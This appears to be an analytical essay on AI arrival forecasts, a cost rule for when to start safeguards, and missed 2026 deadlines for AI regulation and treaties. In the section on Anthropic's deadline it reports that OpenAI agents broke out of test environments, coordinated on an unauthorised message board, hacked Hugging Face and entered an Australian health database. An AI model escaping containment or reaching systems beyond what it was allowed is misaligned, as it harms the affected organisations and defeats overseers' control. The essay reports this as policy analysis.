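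Different milestones don't explain the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project. The project's milestone for white-collar work sets a higher standard of skill than the panel's, requiring AI to beat top human experts at virtually every task. Yet the project thinks this may well happen before 2028, while the panel gives its easier milestone about a 20 per cent chance by 2039. The comparison is imperfect because the panel required an affordable product on sale and answered six months earlier, and the project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Those differences might account for a few years of the gap, but hardly for twenty.

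Anyone deciding on a measure needs a date for the milestone that would make it useless. For protecting AI models from theft, that milestone is probably the automated researcher, because a thief who copied one would gain a research staff. For retraining office workers, it is closer to AGI as the panel defines it.

### Changes of mind at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project publishes the revisions to its forecasts. Its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, appeared in 2025 and describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 by publication, and his co-authors' medians ran into the early 2030s. They kept 2027 for the scenario because he still thought it was the single most likely year.

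In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75 per cent. Most of the project's forecasts in 2026 concern an "automated coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates again:

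| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last milestone is harder than the others, but the two forecasters now expect it at least as early.

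The medians do not show most of the uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same definition of an automated coder and run the same model with different inputs. Their medians were about two years apart, but in August Kokotajlo gave a 90 per cent chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90 per cent until October 2070.

The November revision came mainly from a report by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR concluded that AI had caused most of the acceleration. In August, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November was less than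 4 per cent in the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model.

That is fairly strong evidence that one company sped up, since benchmark scores don't depend on what its staff believe. The evidence about what happens next is weaker. Staff told METR in informal polls and interviews that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but people find this hard to judge. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in coding in April, whereas a METR study published in February measured a speed-up of 4 to 20 per cent, which METR thought was too low. If a forecasting model put the probability of something at less than 4 per cent and it then happened, its forecasts probably need wider error bars as well as an earlier median.

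### Two forecasts in the same rule

The act-or-wait rule shows how much this disagreement should change a decision. Solved for the cost of the safeguard as a share of the loss, it tells an organisation to start now when

C/D < h(q − r) / [1 − h(1 − q)]

As before, h is the chance that the hazard is real, r is the chance that the date comes before a safeguard started today would work, and q is the chance that the date comes before a safeguard started after the news would work.

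Two hypothetical forecasters disagree about the date. One thinks it has an even chance of coming within 3 years, and the other within 22 years, which are roughly the panel's two medians for AGI. Both assume that the date has the same chance of coming each year if it hasn't already come, so the probability that it still hasn't come after t years is ½ to the power t/m, where m is the median. The safeguard takes three years to build, the news arrives in two years, and both forecasters think the hazard is 50 per cent likely to be real.

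For the first forecaster, r is 0.50 and q is 0.69, so the date has a 19 per cent chance of falling in the two years that waiting would lose. The most that a safeguard can be worth starting now for is

0.5 × 0.185 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.315) = 11 per cent of the loss

For the second, r is 0.09 and q is 0.15, which leaves about 6 per cent for those two years:

0.5 × 0.056 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.854) = 5 per cent of the loss

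The two forecasters' dates are 19 years apart, but the most each can justify spending on a safeguard differs by a factor of little more than two. If the loss would be 200, the first should start any safeguard that costs less than about 22, and the second any that costs less than about 10. They would disagree about one that costs 15, but both should start one that costs 8 and wait on one that costs 30. Someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should start any that costs less than about 17.

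The percentage also doesn't keep rising as the median date gets closer. Any median between two and seven years away gives 10 or 11 per cent, Ord's median of 12 years gives 7, and a median of 22 years gives 5. A median of one year also gives 5 per cent, because a safeguard that takes three years to build would probably come too late. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, its case for starting a three-year building programme is no stronger than the panel's, but it has much more reason to look for a faster safeguard.

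Changing the other assumptions can matter more than changing the date:

| Assumption changed | Worth up to, if the median is 3 years | Worth up to, if the median is 22 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% of the loss | 5% of the loss |
| Hazard only 10% likely to be real | 2% | 0.6% |
| Hazard 90% likely to be real | 23% | 22% |
| Lead time of 1 year | 20% | 5% |
| Lead time of 10 years | 2% | 3% |
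| News never comes | 25% | 45% |

When both forecasters are nearly sure that the hazard is real, they should pay almost the same. The second forecaster will very probably have to buy the safeguard anyway, so waiting saves little. But people who expect AI soon often think it more dangerous too. If the first forecaster thinks the hazard 90 per cent likely and the second thinks it 10 per cent likely, the first should pay up to 23 per cent and the second up to 0.6 per cent. Most of their disagreement is then about danger, though they may believe it is about dates.

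If the safeguard takes ten years to prepare, or if no new information is coming, the forecaster who expects AI later should pay more for the safeguard, because it is more likely to be ready before AI arrives.

Of the assumptions here, the constant yearly chance brings the two forecasters closest to agreement. It gives the later forecaster a 34 per cent chance of arrival within 13 years, whereas the experts on the panel gave roughly 20. Spreading that 20 per cent evenly over the 13 years lowers the later forecaster's justified cost from 5 per cent to about 3, so the gap between the two forecasters grows from a factor of two to nearly four. As with a date that everyone knows, a forecaster who was certain that arrival was at least five years away should wait, and one who was certain that it was less than three years away should spend the money elsewhere. The narrowness of a forecast can therefore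 matter more than its median, and confident people on both sides have less reason to start this safeguard than people who are unsure.

### Preparing for several dates

Ord thinks nearly everyone should be unsure when advanced AI will arrive. Well-informed people disagree, and many of them are uncertain themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030. It gave a 10 per cent chance of arrival within about a year and a 10 per cent chance of arrival more than 25 years away. The chance of arrival was 28 per cent during the US presidential term then under way, 35 per cent during the next term, 13 per cent during the one after that and 24 per cent later. A government that planned only for the likeliest term would have had about a one-in-three chance of planning for the right period.

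Ord warns against two responses to this uncertainty. A minister may pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or a government may wait for the uncertainty to resolve, which Ord thinks is very unlikely before the events occur. If he is right, the bottom row of the table applies, and the case for acting now is much stronger than the two-year calculation suggests.

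His remedy is to hedge, which means supporting some measures that pay off if AI comes soon and others that pay off if it comes late, with somewhat more weight on early arrival than its probability alone would justify. The world is least prepared for early arrival, so extra effort goes further there. To illustrate, give early arrival a 30 per cent chance, and say that the world will have spent $1 billion on preparations by then, compared with $10 billion if AI comes late. If every doubling of spending does the same amount of good, another million dollars does ten times as much in the early case. Even after weighting by the probabilities, a million aimed at early arrival is worth

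(0.3 × 10) / 0.7 ≈ 4.3

times as much as a million aimed at late arrival.

That reasoning depends on few other people preparing for early arrival. Ord thinks this is true of governments, universities and charities in general. It may not be true of people who already work on AI risk, among whom he sees far more appeals for work that assumes very short timelines than for work that assumes long ones. He suspects they are betting on an early date rather than hedging.

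Ord once thought he had no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five (r = 0.2 in the rule), so the book would keep 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or training students. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He also observes that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours doing some of it directly today.

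A plan for 2035 can't rely much on present conditions. Nine years before Ord wrote, nobody had built a large language model. By 2035, different companies may lead the field, different people will hold office, and voters may have strong feelings about AI. People may also have stopped listening to those who warned of 2027. This is partly why Ord wants forecasters to give ranges, since most people treat a single year as a deadline and may complain if nothing has happened by then.

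Hedging works less well for measures that can't be divided, a weakness Ord doesn't dwell on. A government can fund both quick and slow research, but it can't half-ban a technology or build half a secure data centre. For such measures, it still has to choose, or find a signal for when to commit.

### Acting on a signal

Forecasters who disagree about 2028 could both accept a trigger-based rule that takes effect once AI can do a stated kind of research. For the rule to work, the trigger has to come early enough:

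W > d + L

Here W is the time between the trigger and the date, d is the time people need to detect the trigger and agree that it has happened, and L is the lead time of the measure.

OpenAI's two goals, for example, are 18 months apart. It announced its research intern in September 2026 and wants its automated researcher by March 2028. A government that waited for the first before preparing for the second, and took three months to confirm the claim, would have 15 months left to put a measure in place. A three-year programme would finish 21 months after OpenAI's target date.

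Confirmation may take much longer than three months. METR's figures date the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, but METR published them on 5 November 2026, after an investigation of about 11 weeks. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because nobody can distinguish a new trend from a good month until more data come in. But outsiders also had poor information. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. Anthropic published another report in August. METR, which saw a private version and other internal data, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

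If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, at most 14 months were left when METR published its report. The public learned of the trigger about halfway between when it happened and the latest date in the forecast.

Vague wording adds to the delay. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her reading of the report and the policy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. He also defended the company's redactions, because details of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster. A company can have good commercial reasons for hiding the measurement that a trigger depends on,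 so the rule should give an inspector the right to see it.

Sudden jumps are harder to deal with. At the start of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the longest software tasks that AI could do with 80 per cent success took a human about an hour and a half. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. A trigger set at two hours would have given almost no warning before AI reached three.

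Setting the trigger lower allows for jumps but causes more false alarms, as happened with the American system for detecting atomic tests. Shortening L in advance usually works better. Once somebody has written the law, trained the inspectors or finished the design, a late trigger does much less harm. The trigger can then settle only the final part of the decision, because the preparations still have to start on the basis of a forecast.

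### Measures that don't depend on a date

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, doubt that anyone can reliably forecast AI's abilities or harms. They compare AI to other complex systems, such as financial markets and epidemics, where small changes can spread and grow very large. They recommend that governments build the capacity to intervene early and on a large scale, keep revising their rules, and set risk thresholds that trigger action.

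Kolt and colleagues also argue that the case for strong measures can weaken as people learn more. Closing a border does most good before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it, and little good afterwards. But officials who act that early will sometimes close borders against a harmless disease. Kolt and colleagues propose making the rules easy to change, but they note that existing AI rules rarely specify what information would lead to a change. For example, it is unclear what the EU would need to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list. They don't think this is necessarily a fault, since nobody can write a rule for every contingency, but it does mean that even a law designed to be easy to change may not be changed in time.

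Resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm of many kinds, makes the forecast less important because part of its benefit doesn't depend on AI. Imagine a hospital that could spend 20 on backup systems to avoid a loss of 200 in an AI-driven cyberattack. The systems cost 10 per cent of the loss, so on the original assumptions the forecaster with the 3-year median should buy them and the one with the 22-year median should wait. If the systems would also save 15 in ordinary power cuts and computer failures, protection against the AI attack has to be worth only the remaining 5, or 2.5 per cent of the loss, and both forecasters should buy.

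Easily replaceable encryption had the same advantage in December 2026. But resilience works best against harms that leave somebody able to recover. It is a poor substitute for preventing a permanent seizure of power, which is the harm that leads people to discuss AI deadlines.

### The cost of delaying the benefits

The rule's C is easy to underestimate. It includes the price of a safeguard and, if the safeguard slows AI down, the good that AI would have done in the meantime. This matters most to people who expect AI soon. If the median forecast is 22 years away, a safeguard that takes three years to prepare will probably be ready before anyone needs it, without delaying AI. With a median of 3 years, it has an even chance of being late unless somebody holds AI back. Delaying every possible date by a year would raise the safeguard's chance of being ready in time from 50 to 63 per cent. Lifland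 and colleagues therefore want an industry-wide pause or a much slower pace.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to estimate the harm of delaying superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient might die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 62 million people die every year, and superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing.

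His simplest model counts only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. With the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would have about 1,400. If launching superintelligence carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, it raises their life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent, which is still much more danger than most people would accept in any other technology.

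That calculation compares launching now with never launching. The choice between now and later depends on how fast safety improves. In Bostrom's model about 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of delay, so when the prize is 1,400 years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if

0.975 × (1 − risk next year) > 1 − risk now

A delay that cuts the risk from 20 per cent to 17 passes this test, but if the risk starts at 5 per cent, the delay has to cut it roughly in half. Bostrom therefore finds that launching at once is usually best when the risk is low, and that otherwise the best delay is in most cases a few years. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longer for people who care less about the distant future, since the extra centuries of life count for less to them.

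The argument usefully corrects the idea that a pause is harmless, since deaths during a delay are as irreversible as any harm from going ahead. But its enormous tolerance for risk comes from two assumptions, that success would give people centuries of extra life and that only people now alive count. Bostrom is open about the second in a note accompanying *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He explains that he had planned to analyse the question without that restriction but left that analysis out for length, and that other important factors are missing too.

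Including future generations changes the answer. If civilisation could otherwise last a million years, a year's delay loses a millionth of its future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would then justify a century's delay, ignoring other dangers during that time. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be right on this view. Olle Häggström, who at 58 has a personal stake in both the cures and the danger, calls the case for accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent.

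Most governments' values lie somewhere between these extremes. They care about their citizens' grandchildren, but not about people a million years from now, and they don't usually approve a project that might kill people on the grounds that those people would have died eventually. For these governments, a delay does harm, but a large enough reduction in risk can justify it. Anyone who proposes a delay should estimate how much it would reduce the risk, as well as the date.

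For many settings of his model, Bostrom prefers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system capable of AGI, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. People would learn most during that pause because they could test the system itself. But the pause would come when the system is most worth stealing and its owner has the most to gain by deploying it. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

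## Deadlines for AI rules that fell due in 2026

Several deadlines for regulating AI have already passed, though nobody can yet check most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Anthropic urged governments to act by 30 April 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. A campaign launched in 2025 urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do.

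All of these are declared dates. Whether people met one doesn't show whether it was a real deadline. A deadline was false if people could have taken the same measure a year later with little harm.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

On 31 October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months because the window for preventing risks was "closing fast". Its main evidence was how quickly AI models were improving. The best score it cited on a test of real software problems had risen from under 2 per cent to 49 per cent in a year. On the hardest section of a graduate-level science test, scores had risen from 38.8 to 77.3 per cent, close to the human experts' 81.2. Anthropic reasoned that the same skills would help people attack computers or make biological weapons. It admitted that models were only slightly more useful for making such weapons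 than existing software and the internet, but thought the difference was growing rapidly.

Anthropic didn't explain why it chose eighteen months. About a year earlier, it had warned that AI might pose real risks in these areas within two to three years, or between late 2025 and late 2026. The end of April 2026 is in the middle of that range. Anthropic also wrote that it didn't know exactly when the dangers would arrive, so the date was a rough estimate at best.

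Anthropic wanted a law requiring AI companies to publish safety policies like its own, which set out in advance which model abilities would trigger which safeguards. Companies would also publish risk tests of each new generation of models, and there would be some way to verify what they published. Anthropic wanted the law to be simple and narrow, and to encourage good policies, since a company could otherwise publish a very weak one. It preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would be quick enough, so it wanted the states to act as a backstop. It feared that delay would lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held up progress without preventing the risks.

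When the eighteen months ended, the main American law of this kind was California's SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. The European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but EU lawmakers adopted them before Anthropic's appeal.

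| What Anthropic wanted | In American law on 30 April 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policies | California | New York and Illinois, from January 2027 |
| Independent checks | No annual audits | Illinois, annual audits from 2028 |
| A federal law | None | None by early December 2026 |

The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will start at least twenty months after Anthropic's deadline. Incentives for good policies are still weak. New York's law covers developers with revenue above $500 million, so its maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

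The federal government acted in June 2026, but not as Anthropic had recommended. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system with many open questions. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. This is fairly close to the hasty regulation that Anthropic, one of the first companies affected, had warned about.

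Governments partly met the deadline. They could still make rules afterward, as Illinois did when it passed a stricter law about three months later.

The warning has proved more accurate than its date. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this and adds that another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database of health statistics. OpenAI is a Californian company and SB 53 had been in force for six months, so it is doubtful that more laws requiring companies to publish policies would have prevented these incidents.

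The deadline in Anthropic's appeal probably had little effect on lawmakers. California's legislature had already passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed a month before the appeal, and SB 53 was the legislature's second attempt.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select targets and apply force without human intervention. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in the policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" on these weapons. The instrument would ban those that work without human control and can't comply with the laws of war, and regulate the rest. That October, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for the same deadline. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* describes the rules as a preventive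 measure and adds that "it is not too late to take action".

The 2026 deadline suited the diplomatic calendar. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially inhumane weapons. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to work until 2026 on the elements of an agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. The peace research institute SIPRI (2025) called the end of 2026 a critical juncture because the experts' mandate would expire just as the convention held its Review Conference. States would then have to decide whether to open negotiations, but they could hardly also conclude them at the same conference, so negotiations for a 2026 treaty had to start well before it.

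There were early signs that states would miss the date. Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that they would need a new forum to meet it. InfoCom's *Οι μεγάλες δυνάμεις απορρίπτουν τη συμφωνία για τα αυτόνομα όπλα* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain signed a list of 20 non-binding principles. The United States and China didn't sign, although the United States had supported a milder text at an earlier summit. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a prisoner's dilemma, since governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries move fast. The Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reports that Guterres and the Red Cross renewed their call in August, saying that "this year must mark a turning point".

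On 21 November 2026 the Review Conference gave the experts two more years to develop an agreement. They will also recommend whether it should be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, and the countries building the weapons are the most likely to do so. Even if each member independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, there would be only a 28 per cent chance that all of them would accept it.

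The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes her as saying that the path to a binding treaty is "still open". It also reports that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, accused governments of "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said governments had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year.

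The same report describes 2026 as Guterres's deadline for *launching* negotiations, but in his 2023 texts he asked states to conclude them by then. States missed both deadlines, unless the experts' new mandate counts as a negotiation.

Nakamitsu is right that nothing became impossible when the deadline was missed in November 2026, but delay does make a ban harder. Activists say that drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though no army has deployed them widely. Armies that come to depend on such drones will have the kind of vested interest that Harold Urey saw in countries with atomic bombs. Governments can still ban a weapon at that stage, as the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines shows, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. If the 163 states negotiate in another forum, they may get a strong text that those three countries don't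 join either.

The date affected what diplomats did because the experts' mandate was about to lapse, but it put little pressure on the governments that mattered most. A deadline makes negotiators give way only if missing it would be worse for them. The United States and Russia didn't want a binding treaty, so they lost nothing when 2026 passed without one. An extension was the easiest outcome for everyone to accept.

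### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025 at the start of the UN General Assembly's annual meetings, asks governments to agree on AI prohibitions, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Its examples of what to prohibit include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and using it for mass surveillance, but it leaves the final list to scientists and diplomats.

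The campaign argues that AI may soon become much harder for people to control, so governments must act before then. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes one of the organisers, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, as saying that countries which can't agree on what to do with AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do". Seeking agreement only on prohibitions is a sensible way to shorten a negotiation. But the campaign didn't explain why governments had to act by the end of 2026 in particular, and it gave them just over fifteen months. Diplomats had already spent more than a decade on autonomous weapons, which are on the campaign's list of examples, so reaching an agreement with enforcement in that time would have required much faster diplomacy.

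With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have no such agreement. They have produced several weaker texts:

- On 21 September, 22 leaders called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and asked UN members to consider a new institution, which would bring governments together when AI passes defined thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.
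- The United States and China made a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation.
- On 9 November, governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, supported a text drawn up in Paris. The companies promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports.

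None of these texts contains an enforceable red line, so governments will miss the 31 December deadline unless they reach an unlikely agreement this month. It is less clear whether the deadline was a false one. Missing it will not prevent an agreement in 2027, and in one respect agreement has become easier. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped to negotiate a UN agreement on digital cooperation, recalls that some developing countries suspected at the time that talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology. She told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that a consensus on discussing safety is now emerging. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the September statement.

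The American position leaves little room for an agreement on red lines for AI. On 23 September, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Without the United States, red lines would not bind the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, had already described agreement among 193 member states as "almost impossible". He also mentions a warning from the UN's scientific panel that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act.

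The deadline probably changed little. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. A campaign that began in 2025 may have contributed to this increase, but recent events are a more likely cause. The leaders who signed the September statement pointed to AI systems that had evaded safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

Supporters of the original date have mostly replaced it. Organisers of the red lines campaign recall in *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026) that they asked for an agreement by the end of 2026. They now want governments to open negotiations immediately and to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, until it can be done safely. Guterres named a new deadline at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, asking states to develop a framework for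 managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*).

It won't be easy to tell whether governments have met this deadline, because on the same day Guterres also asked them only to "begin discussions" on the framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A first meeting in October 2027 would satisfy that request but not meet the deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to press for the framework. Each replaced date also makes the next one harder to believe, a problem climate campaigners have too. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the summit that "the horse has already bolted", but she still wants governments to regulate.

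### Proposals to pace development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is partly a request for option value, because the tools would let governments slow AI down later if they decided they needed to.

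Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Others in the industry, including the heads of Nvidia and Meta, want to continue at full speed. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports this split. It also reports that several executives signed an agreement with President Trump in September that relies mainly on self-regulation.

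In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require leading AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The wait would slow development very little at first and much more if AI took over the research. Suppose a company needs twelve months to get from one much stronger model to the next. If a three-month wait is added in full, the cycle takes fifteen months and progress runs at 80 per cent of its former speed. If automated research cut the twelve months to one, the same wait would make the cycle four months, and progress would run at 25 per cent of the speed it could have reached. The rule would therefore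 tighten automatically, much as a trigger-based rule is supposed to, without anyone having to prove that an acceleration had begun. Someone would still have to decide which models count as much stronger, and companies would have a reason to improve theirs in many small steps.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry is shaping the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because if every leading company has to wait equally long, the ones in front stay in front. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's version, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk,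 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, a possibility Anthropic had raised in 2024. But state laws were governments' main achievement in Anthropic's eighteen-month window, and a weak federal law could undo part of them. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

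The charge fits other parts of the plan less well. It would be strange for a company that cares only about profit to want the government to have the power to block training, since it would be among the first affected. The July letter came from employees, who asked for tools rather than rules that would burden smaller competitors. Even if some supporters are self-interested, their motives don't determine whether the measures would work.

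The measures also differ in how long they take to prepare. The Commerce Department showed in June that the US government can stop a model without a new law. Knowing which model to stop is harder, because it requires reliable tests and evaluators who already understand the companies' systems. If the government starts looking for evaluators only when it wants to slow AI down, the wait of 60 to 90 days may be over before they finish their first assessment.

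## AI chips and the argument for acting before 2028

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The United States has mainly used these controls to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and Anthropic had urged the government to tighten the controls on chips a month earlier. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, argues that if the United States and its allies act now, they may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. The chips matter because they supply compute, the computing power companies need to train and run AI models.

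### Anthropic's case

The 2028 date comes from Anthropic's forecast that transformative AI will have arrived by then, in the form of a "country of geniuses in a data center".

Anthropic thinks that a Chinese lead in AI, or even a tie, would do serious harm. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which limits how much they can repress, and AI could do that work instead. Anthropic also expects armies to start using new AI abilities within weeks. If China and the United States were level, companies in both countries would be tempted to release models without testing them properly.

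The proposed measure is to restrict China's compute further. Chinese developers have talented researchers, plenty of data and cheap electricity, but too few chips. American models are still only some months ahead, which Anthropic blames on several loopholes:

- **Smuggling.** US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
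- **Overseas data centres.** Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. In May 2026, US export law covered selling a chip but not renting out its computing power.
- **Chipmaking equipment.** China can't get the most advanced machines for printing chips, but the controls on older machines and their maintenance have gaps.
- **Copying.** Chinese companies also train models on the outputs of American ones, which chip controls hinder only indirectly.

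The argument for acting in 2026 assumes that the United States' lead will grow by itself. A company with more compute can run more experiments and find better training methods, and its models then help to build their successors. That would be the kind of lock-in that favoured QWERTY. But Anthropic also writes that the competition has no finish line. If so, the United States would have to keep defending its lead, and the contest would still be open in 2029.

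Anthropic says little about lead time, although it would strengthen the case for acting before 2028. Chips last for several years, so stopping new sales only slowly affects what a developer can train. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the United States updated its controls in 2023. If the lag were again about two years, new controls would have to start by the end of 2026 to make much difference in 2028.

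Anthropic competes with the Chinese AI companies it wants to restrict. In the good scenario it describes, those companies hardly compete for customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies", and it also wants the US government to promote exports of American AI. This commercial interest is a reason to check Anthropic's figures carefully, though Nvidia, which long resisted tighter controls, has a lot of money at stake on the other side.

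### How large the advantage is

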